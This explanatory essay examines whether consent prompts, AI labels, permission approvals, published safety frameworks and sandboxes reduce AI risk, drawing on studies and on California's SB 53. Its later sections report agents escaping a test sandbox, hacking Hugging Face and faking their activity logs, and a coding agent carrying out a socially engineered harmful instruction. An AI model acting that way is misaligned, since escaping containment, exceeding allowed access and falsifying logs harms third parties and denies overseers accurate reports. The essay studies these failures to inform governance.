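# Compliance theatre and containment theatre: do consent, policies, audits and sandboxes make AI safer?

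## What makes a safety measure theatre?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) try to limit the harm it can do in two broad ways. They produce documents (risk assessments, policies, consent notices, certificates), and they put technical barriers around the systems. Either can fail to provide any protection. A company may fill in a risk form for a new AI product and file it, and no engineer changes any code as a result. A developer may test a powerful model in a computing environment that is meant to be sealed but, because of a mistake in the settings, has an open connection to the internet. The faulty barrier may leave the developer's staff worse off than having none, because they are running tests they would never have run on a network they knew was open.

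Critics use *compliance theatre* to describe documents, consents, checklists or certificates that satisfy a requirement but leave the risk unchanged. *Containment theatre* is a technical barrier that people believe confines an AI system but that leaves open the routes by which harm would occur. The first criticism is common and goes by several names, including "performative compliance" in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of how AI practitioners interpret regulation. The second term is rare and has no settled definition. The nearest scholarly match is probably in *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which distinguishes a containment breach, where harm escapes the test environment, from a failure where someone tampers with the apparatus or its records, or claims more than the tests support, and the system gains approval that the evidence does not justify. Both failures can occur together when people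 trust a test environment that leaks.

Thinking of containment as a place where the AI sits safely enclosed is one source of misplaced trust. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), an analysis of security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in which misconfigured infrastructure played a part, warns against this view. Containment is better understood as a rule that the whole system has to keep enforcing. An edit to a configuration file can break that rule on any day, so passing one inspection doesn't show that the AI will stay contained.

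Four kinds of measure recur in the debate. Consent lets a user decide whether to allow a use of personal data or the next action of an agent (an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages). A written policy commits an organisation in advance to what it will test, forbid or do in an emergency. In an audit, someone examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports the result. A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program or agent can read, change and contact. In law, a regulatory sandbox is a trial that a regulator supervises under relaxed rules. Such a trial need not include any technical barrier to confine the system being tested.

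### Where the idea comes from

The security technologist Bruce Schneier popularised the theatrical metaphor. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward he visited, where staff put radio tags on babies' ankles and an alarm went off if a tag passed the door. Schneier concluded that the tags served mainly to reassure mothers, and defined security theatre as "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". Mother Jones' *security theater* (2009) reproduces a stricter definition of his, which covers measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security at all. His example is the guard in an office lobby who checks each visitor's photo ID, although nobody has explained what the check prevents.

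The 2007 definition depends on a measure's purpose, and the later one on its effect. They can give different results, since a measure intended to reassure people might still work. Effect seems the better criterion for AI, because outsiders can rarely see a developer's motives but can sometimes test what a measure does.

Sociologists had described the same pattern thirty years earlier, with less mockery. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that schools, hospitals and firms adopt many formal programmes that have little to do with their daily work because doing so brings legitimacy. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organisation has (a personnel department, say), and an organisation that conforms gains support and resources whether or not the new department makes it work any better. The formal rules often clash with the work, so managers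 let the work diverge from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers also turn inspection into a ceremony, and data on results disappear. Hospitals, in their account, undertake to treat patients, not to cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees take credentials at face value, because checking would disturb an arrangement that suits everyone.

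The theory predicts that this behaviour will be most common where results are hard to judge, as they are in AI safety. A year without a catastrophe could be the result of a good safeguard or of luck.

None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought the confidence that ceremony creates was "in no way fraudulent", since people who assume good faith in one another often make things work behind the scenes. But *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) found that some firms decouple policy from practice on purpose. It drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations, and in other firms under the same pressure, the gap had emerged without anyone planning it.

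Michael Power, a professor at the London School of Economics, applied the argument to checking itself in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), and his later work covered risk management. According to a case study for the REF, the British assessment of university research, Power argued that requiring risk systems to be auditable led to box-ticking and drew attention away from risks that were difficult to audit. The focus on single firms also hid the risk in the connections between them, as the financial crisis showed. A separate problem is that auditors often depend for their fees on the organisations they examine. Maltby disputes Power's larger thesis in the title of *There is no such thing as audit society*, but grants that his terms have spread far beyond accounting. The same caution applies to AI, where a catchy name for a failing can spread widely before anyone has counted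 how often the failing occurs.

The US Civil Rights Act outlawed discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a summary of a 1992 article by the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman, employers therefore decided what it meant and measured their own compliance. In her book *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) called the result symbolic compliance and argued that courts came to defer to it. A company could point to its grievance procedure, and a judge would count it as evidence of fair treatment. AI law leaves a similar gap. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) observes that the European Union's AI Act and comparable frameworks tell organisations what to assure but not how to produce the evidence.

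*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) separated two gaps that "decoupling" had come to cover. In *policy–practice decoupling*, an organisation has a policy and does not follow it. For example, an AI developer might require a safety review before each release but let teams skip it when a deadline is close. In everyday practice, according to *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, most teams treat compliance as a matter of risk registers and slide decks that have no connection to the code that trains the model.

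In *means–ends decoupling*, people follow a policy but it doesn't produce the intended result. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from American healthcare. Developers who were explicitly concerned about racial bias built a model to allocate extra care to high-risk patients. They used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers' concern, though real, didn't help because they had built the bias into the quantity the model predicted.

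Bromley and Powell considered this second gap more common and more consequential than the first, since organisations now face growing pressure to do what their policies say. They also said it makes internal structures more complex, keeps organisations in constant reform, and diverts resources from their core goals. Stricter enforcement does not close the gap. An inspector who checks whether the safety review took place will catch the team that skipped it, but would have passed the healthcare developers when checking whether they had considered bias.

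### A test for theatre

Whether a measure is theatre depends on a comparison between two worlds, one with the measure and one without it. Risk is the sum, over all the harms that could occur, of the probability of each harm times the loss it would cause:

$$R = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

A safety measure is theatre when it greatly reduces the risk people believe they face but barely reduces the actual risk.

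Schneier's baby tags are meant to prevent infant abduction, which is rare. About 233 abductions had occurred in the United States over 22 years, with some 4 million births a year, which gives a risk of roughly 1 in 375,000 per baby. Infant mortality, at 1 in 145, was about 2,600 times as large. Even a flawless tag could remove only the abduction risk, so $R_0 - R_1$ is tiny, but the tag may considerably reassure a mother who watches a stranger carry her baby off for a blood test.

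A before-and-after comparison isn't enough to show that a safety measure works, because something else may have caused the improvement. Infant abductions from hospitals had already fallen steeply by 2007, and Schneier attributes the fall mostly to hospital education programmes. A hospital that compared its figures from before and after it began tagging babies might well have credited the tags. An AI developer that adopts a new policy in the same month as it releases a better-behaved model can make the same mistake by crediting the policy with the better behaviour.

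The sum must also include harms that the measure does not address, because, as Power's point about easily audited risks suggests, a measure can shrink one term and let another grow. Gebbie and Gebbie (2026), in *The Ethics of LLM Sandbox and Persona Dynamics*, draw the same lesson from banking. Referring to the trading losses at Société Générale and the "London Whale" affair, they describe formal safety systems that became performances while the real exposure moved elsewhere. They think chatbots repeat the pattern when a safety filter suppresses a true but uncomfortable answer, because the user then acts on a distorted picture of the world. This argument by analogy does not show how often such harm occurs, but it identifies a term that a count of blocked outputs would leave out.

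The effect of a safeguard that is hardest to see is the extra risk people take because it reassures them. Suppose a company deploys an AI agent 100 times a year and 1% of deployments end in a serious failure, so it expects 100 × 0.01 = 1 failure a year. A new safeguard cuts the failure rate to 0.9%. The managers feel safer and double the number of deployments to 200. Expected failures rise to 200 × 0.009 = 1.8 a year, an 80% increase, even though each deployment is 10% less likely to end in a serious failure.

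At the new rate, the company could have made about 111 deployments before its expected failures exceeded the old figure of 1.0. For 200 deployments to stay within that figure, the safeguard would have had to cut the rate to 0.5%. Managers who wrongly believed that it had halved the rate would have been acting reasonably, given that belief, in making 200 deployments.

The extra failures count against the safeguard only if it caused the growth in deployments. If the company would have gone to 200 deployments anyway, it would have had 2.0 expected failures without the safeguard, so the safeguard prevented 0.2 of them. The additional hundred deployments also presumably did some good, which a count of failures ignores.

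A safety measure that causes harm through false confidence is worse than theatre because it increases the actual risk. Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, suggest that safety measures in human-like chatbots may do harm in a similar way. On their account, developers tune the chatbot's personality to be well behaved, the pleasant personality deepens the user's attachment, and that attachment causes the harm, while responsibility passes to the user. Confirming this would require comparing users of the tuned chatbot with users of an untuned one.

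The same mismatch can develop over time even if the measure doesn't change. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report of one of his talks, records an audience objection that if the situation deteriorates, people will keep the good feeling the theatre gave them and so underestimate the threat. AI models change quickly, so a user's trust in a safeguard may have formed when the model behind it was much less capable.

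### What the charge does not establish

A measure can fail without being theatre. If a sandbox stops 99 of every 100 attempts by agents to get out, $R_0 - R_1$ is large, and it would be a serious mistake to remove the sandbox because the hundredth attempt succeeded and made the news. The environment with the open internet connection is different, because it could never have stopped an agent that used that connection. The two incidents may look identical from the outside. To tell them apart, investigators need to find out how the agent got out and whether the barrier covered that route at all.

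A safety measure without evidence of benefit may still work, and for many measures nobody has run the comparison that would settle it. Kroll and colleagues describe much AI auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning that their benefit hasn't been shown, and treat the value of documentation as an empirical question. In their view, a document does very little by itself but can be crucial when people use it to work through design choices, deployment decisions and the aftermath of incidents. Otherwise it risks becoming one of the "expensive but meaningless rituals" that Power described.

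The opinions of the people who do the work only partly fill the gap. In *Engaged AI Governance*, practitioners sorted regulatory requirements by impact and effort. They rated technical documentation, data governance and risk management as high effort and low impact, and transparency to users and human oversight as low effort and high impact. But nobody measured the impact, and a document written for a regulator may well look useless to the engineer who has to write it. The ratings are better evidence of how carefully people are likely to fill in the forms, since the study concludes that staff who experience compliance as box-ticking will approach it that way.

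Some measures are also criticised for not doing something they were never meant to do. A model card is a short, standardised description of an AI model and its properties. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) points out that such documents are meant to communicate, not to stop a deployment, so it is not a defect that a model card blocks nothing. A model card becomes theatre when someone relies on it to stop a deployment.

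Reassurance also has legitimate uses, and Schneier wrote his 2007 essay partly to defend it. After some highly publicised poisonings in the 1980s, manufacturers began to seal over-the-counter medicines in tamper-resistant packaging. A poisoner with a syringe can defeat this packaging, but the public's fear was far greater than the danger, and the packaging brought the two closer together. This defence works only when $P_0$ is higher than $R_0$, meaning that people are more afraid than they should be. If they already underestimate the risk, the same packaging makes their judgement worse. Schneier thought security theatre was usually not worth it.

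A safety measure can also be useful in law. A hospital that tags babies is in a stronger position before a jury, whether or not the tags protect them. Records can help other people too. Kroll and colleagues note that a whistle-blower can use a failed test or a critical audit as evidence, even when the company's leadership ignored it. Consent has a justification that does not depend on accident rates. A person who agrees or refuses to share medical data with an AI service has exercised a right to decide, and would have that right even if every user made the same choice. That does not show that consent made anyone safer, and a company that offers it as a safety measure has to meet the same test as a company that offers a sandbox.

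## Do consent prompts and warnings protect anyone?

Consent is meant to reduce harm by letting the person at risk say no. For this to work, they have to notice the request, understand it, judge the risk and be able to refuse without consequences they can't bear. The harm also has to be one that would fall on them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of these five conditions is met in 80% of the cases that met the earlier ones. Consent then works as intended in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of cases. Even if the wording were so clear that everyone who noticed the request understood it, the figure would rise only to 41%, so a well-written notice can still achieve little.

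### Notices that the law requires

The broadest criticism of this way of protecting people is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010). They searched the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan and found several hundred that require a better-informed party, such as a lender or a car-repair shop, to give standard information to its customers. They then reviewed the empirical research on such rules and concluded that disclosure generally fails to inform people or improve their decisions. They think the failure is inherent in the technique, because too many people have to succeed at too many things. The lawmaker must choose the right information, the business must present it faithfully, and the customer must read it, understand it and work out how it applies to their own case. They also argue that disclosure displaces better regulation,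 presumably because legislators who have required a notice feel they have dealt with the problem.

Each notice that lawmakers add also leaves readers with less attention for the others, which becomes clear only when the notices are considered together. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) gives the example of a mortgage form that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had carefully simplified. The form did well in the Bureau's laboratory tests, but a borrower who signs a real mortgage receives it as one of at least 50 forms, which together easily exceed a hundred pages.

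Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize pre-packaged notices that lawmakers design for everyone, but they don't deny that information can help people decide. Bubb disputes their verdict in *TMI?*, a review of their later book, and considers the best design for disclosure still undetermined. A survey of so many fields can't show whether a particular notice works. Cookie banners allow a stricter test, because researchers can randomly assign different banners to different visitors.

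Cookies are small files that websites store on visitors' devices, often to track them for advertising. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) examined 1,000 notices from popular European websites and found that about 86% offered either no options or only a confirmation button. They then varied the notice that 82,890 visitors saw on a German shopping site. When every kind of tracking was off by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for all purposes.

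American volunteers behaved very differently in a later experiment. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had them install a browser extension that showed randomly chosen cookie banners on thousands of websites and enforced their choices where it could. When the banner didn't steer them either way, people accepted all cookies on 61% of the sites they visited in their normal browsing. The two studies differ in country and in much else, but a "yes" took one click in the American experiment and several deliberate choices in the German one, so it would be unwise to treat either figure as people's considered judgement of the risk.

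People also consent more often when refusing takes more effort. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) found that removing the "reject all" button from a banner's first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only 12.6% of the websites it covered showed "reject all" on the same page as "accept all". In the American experiment, 52.2% of participants believed that closing a banner rejected cookies, although most US websites treat it as acceptance. The average banner took up 7.34 seconds of a participant's time. Farronato and colleagues estimated that if every site had a banner, a user who visited 53 websites a week would lose about $4 worth of time a week, valued at $36 an hour.

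These experiments measured people's choices and did not count harms. The amount of tracking on websites gives indirect evidence of the effect on harm. Utz and colleagues report that after the GDPR took effect, the number of outside services on European websites barely changed, while consent notices spread to about 62% of popular sites.

### Labels and reminders that something is AI

A label that marks a text or a chatbot as AI requires no decision from the user. It is meant to make people more cautious about an argument by telling them a machine produced it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o model in favour of one of four little-debated policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some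 participants that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. They told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the message persuaded them about as much as it persuaded everyone else. The estimated difference between seeing the AI label and seeing no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so any effect of the label was probably small.

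The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. Both this result and that of Gallegos and colleagues can be true, because people can think less of a source and still adopt its conclusion. The earlier experiment recorded people's opinions of an argument, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds.

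Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a position on one of 60 policy issues. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

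Attitudes moved by 12.6 points in the group without a label, 13.1 points in the group with the AI label, and 6.3 points in the group that saw the instructions. The AI label gave participants almost no new information, since 98% or 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Its failure wasn't due to people overlooking it, as 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards.

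Disclosing the chatbot's instructions reduced its influence, at least in a single conversation. But disclosure relies on the people who run the chatbot to report its instructions honestly, and a campaign that orders a chatbot to hide its purpose is unlikely to do so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosures.

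New information doesn't always help, however. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. Stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users who were wrong, and one added that this harms relationships and well-being. These banners made people trust the chatbot less, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends.

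The stronger warnings may still have a small benefit, because their confidence intervals include a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. Even so, Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such warnings give a false sense of protection. This could happen if users who have learned to distrust the chatbot assume they have also corrected for its flattery.

Telling people that a chatbot isn't human can matter when they would otherwise believe it is. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies, with 492 participants, of online exchanges designed to build a relationship quickly. In emotional conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers presented it as human.

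California's law on companion chatbots partly follows this logic. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* also requires a notice at least every three hours reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

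Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and digital media, doubt that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot will help those who sought it out knowing what it is. They argue in an opinion paper that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). This is a hypothesis, and the two researchers call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

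The experiments on labels don't settle the question either, because they tested adults in a single sitting. A teenager who has confided in a companion chatbot for months may react differently. Maeda and Buening call it "harm creep" when harm compounds as a user's attachment grows. If they are right, a notice that describes the risk accurately on the first day will understate it later. The reminder to take a break might still help by interrupting the conversation, even if the user learns nothing from the statement about what the chatbot is.

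### Approving an agent's actions

With a permission prompt, an agent asks the user to approve an action before carrying it out. Unlike a label, a prompt lets the user stop the action by refusing. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, began with this safeguard. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing files, running commands or using the network.

Users approved about 93% of consent prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal in place of one's own judgement, is a related problem, and the two can reinforce each other. In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Bhatt gives the example of a content moderator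 who has to check too many posts flagged by an AI and begins to approve them by default. The two problems need different remedies, because asking less often should relieve fatigue but may not help a user who trusts the agent too much from the start.

An approval rate of 93% doesn't prove that either is happening, because users should approve most of what a well-behaved agent proposes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the user refuses 70. If the refusals are random, they stop 0.7 of the 10 harmful actions on average. If the user is discerning, the refusals may include all 10.

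| How the user decides | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.7 | 69.3 | 9.3 |
| Catches 13.6% of harmful actions | 1.4 | 68.6 | 8.6 |
| Catches every harmful action | 10 | 60 | 0 |

The approval rate is 93% in every row. To put it generally, let $h$ be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful actions that the user refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that the user refuses. The overall refusal rate is

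$$r = hd + (1-h)f$$

If a user refuses 7% of 1,000 proposed actions ($r = 0.07$) and 1% of the actions are harmful ($h = 0.01$), the share of harmful actions refused ($d$) can be anything from 0 to 100%, while the share of harmless actions refused ($f$) falls only from 7.1% to 6.1%. The approval rate limits how high $d$ can be only when harmful proposals outnumber refusals. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were harmful and the user refused 70, at least 30 harmful actions would get through.

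To measure $d$, someone has to plant harmful requests and count how many the users refuse. Anthropic did this in 2026, and the middle row of the table uses its result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the test. 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment, and once per session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Approving the command did not run it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

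Stopping 13.6% of harmful actions is poor protection, but probably better than chance. Claude Code's users were by then approving 97% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same 3% rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous one. The prompts reduce risk unless they lead people to delegate about 16% more actions of the same kind, which would cancel the benefit (1.16 × 0.864 ≈ 1).

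Approval fatigue seems to explain only part of the failure. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they missed about 83% even when they were fresh. Automation bias could account for some of those early misses, as could testers' existing habits or their knowledge that the code wasn't theirs.

The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and 110 would have got past both the check and the tester.

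Data from actual use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work.

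Prompts can also fail because they are switched off or appear too late. In the same company data, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code from an untrusted project run before Claude Code had asked the user whether to trust the project. The company fixed them by making the program wait for the user's answer.

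Users sometimes authorise harm without knowing it. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful instruction. The agent carried it out in 24 of 25 repeats. The test used a single instruction, so 96% isn't a general success rate for such attacks. But it exposes a weakness in any safeguard that checks whether an action is what the user wants, because the user had given the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

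### When asking works better

Anthropic originally justified prompts on the grounds that most Claude Code users are developers, who can read a command and tell what it would do. It doesn't expect the same of office workers who use its Cowork product, so it gave that product fixed limits instead. The distinction is sensible, but expertise doesn't seem to be enough. The people who missed the planted commands were professional testers, and the commands were clearly dangerous.

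Another option is to ask rarely and only about actions that matter, such as those that nobody can undo. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval and 3% of requests for individual permissions, so people evidently do engage with some requests. But many of those rejected plans may only mean that the user preferred another approach, so they don't show that people would catch a dangerous plan. Researchers could test that by planting dangerous plans among the real ones. Asking less often also may not change what people choose. In the American experiment on cookie banners, people who saw banners at most once an hour made much the same choices as people who could see one every ten minutes.

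Experienced users let Claude Code proceed without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more while it is working. A high approval rate in this group may therefore mean that they watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step. Interrupting can stop an agent that is gradually going wrong, if the user notices in time, but not a deletion that takes less than a second.

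Consent may also be worth having as a right, whatever its effect on safety, but a prompt can fail to protect that right. Someone who closes a cookie banner thinking this means "no", on a website that treats it as "yes", has not exercised any control over their data. One remedy is to let people decide once, in their browser, and have every website follow that choice. In the American experiment, 62.4% of participants preferred this to answering each site separately, and Farronato and colleagues estimated that it would leave users $3.70 a week better off than the best banner would.

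### People whom nobody asks

Even perfect consent protects only the person who gives it. Suppose an agent proposes an action that would save its user $20 worth of work but has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage, $500 of it to the user and $9,500 to other people. The user's expected loss is $5, so an attentive, well-informed and selfish user would approve. The total expected loss is $100, five times the value of the work saved.

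Bhatt describes how agents already involve people who never consented. One user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about their ingredients, and whoever answered had to deal with it. An agent with access to its user's email can also work out which contacts reply quickly and tend to say yes. In Bhatt's hypothetical example, an agent needs its user's Social Security number while the user is in a meeting, so it calls the user's mother, who did not install the agent. An attacker who took over the agent could approach her in the same way.

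The same gap exists in data sharing, because what one person reveals can help a company draw conclusions about others. Farronato and colleagues leave such effects out of their calculations, so their finding that users do best when a clear banner treats silence as acceptance reflects only how each user's choice affects that user.

Bhatt would keep an agent's developer responsible even when the agent asks someone to confirm a decision, because "a confirmation prompt is not informed consent". He also suggests notifying people an agent has profiled, so that they can inspect and correct what it has inferred, and capping how many questions an agent may ask people per hour. The notices would add to the disclosures that Ben-Shahar thinks nobody reads, but the cap would protect the restaurant staff even if they had never heard of the agent.

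## Do published safety policies change what AI developers do?

The largest AI developers publish two kinds of safety document. In a frontier safety framework, a developer lists the dangers it tests its strongest models for, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. In a system card, published with a particular model, the developer reports the tests and safeguards it applied to that model. Unlike a consent notice, neither document depends on users reading it. A framework can protect people who have never heard of it if it changes what the developer does.

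A published safety policy might make AI safer in three ways. It may restrain the developer, because managers who have publicly promised to hold back a dangerous model will find it harder to release one when a deadline is close. It may help journalists, employees and officials catch breaches by giving them something to compare with the developer's conduct. Or it may give regulators evidence for better rules, which could reduce harm later even if every developer carries on as before.

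A vague policy does little to constrain developers or expose violations, because almost any conduct is consistent with it. Regulators can learn from a vague policy only if they also get reports of what went wrong, preferably including incidents that hurt nobody.

### What California and the EU make developers write

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and made publishing a safety framework, previously voluntary, a legal duty. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a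 single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law specifies which topics to cover but not how much risk is too much. A developer could comply by promising to stop training at a stated threshold, but apparently also by promising to weigh the options.

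In July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, and developers give most of the detail to the Commission's AI Office instead of publishing it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
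|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Those posing "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions allowed | To the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Report on each model | Public, at release | To the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
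| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

The difference in penalties matters for whether a policy binds. Let *B* be what a developer gains by breaking its policy, *F* the fine, and *q* the chance that the authorities prove the breach and collect. A developer that cared only about money would keep its word when

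$$qF \geq B$$

If a company had revenue of $50 billion a year and an even chance of being caught, SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation would deter it from breaches worth up to $500,000. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion, which would deter breaches worth up to $750 million. If the company expected a new model to earn $5 billion a year, delaying the release by one week would cost it about $96 million. California's fine couldn't make that delay worthwhile unless a court counted the breach as a great many violations.

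Real companies also worry about their reputation, staff resignations and provoking stricter laws, so the formula understates their reasons to comply. But those reasons existed before SB 53. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A requirement for independent audits from 2030 was among the provisions dropped to address opposition, according to another analysis, from the California State Assembly.

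SB 53 also lets developers rewrite their frameworks, but a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise is therefore enforceable only until the developer withdraws it. The law also gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, since a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise it was not required to make.

### The case for "trust but verify"

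The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said SB 53 would help build public trust. Security theatre also builds public trust, so the case for the law has to rest on more than that.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, offers a fuller defence. It argues that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may act only after serious harm has occurred. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says that California still needs better model evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted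 similar frameworks.

This is a reasonable defence of a law that would otherwise look weak, because it holds even if no developer behaves better this year. But it depends on the state learning things it would not otherwise know, and the first large test went badly.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury, and a third involves harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Under these three, a developer whose model could help build a bioweapon would not have to report the theft of its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model)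 until somebody was hurt.

The fourth kind, which requires no victim, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion seems narrower than that, because it exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Since the agents faked parts of their activity logs, a stricter official might have argued that the incident qualified. But the developer first decides whether the risk has materially increased, so officials may never receive a report to review.

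The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Employees could fill some of the gap. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text gives special protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it leaves out contractors. "Illusion" is too strong, because other employees can still use California's general whistle-blower law to report a violation of SB 53. They are in a weaker position if they want to report something dangerous but legal.

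The reports that do arrive stay confidential, but California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. Its first summary may be nearly empty because the reporting threshold is high, and readers could easily take that as evidence of a good safety record.

### What the scores measure

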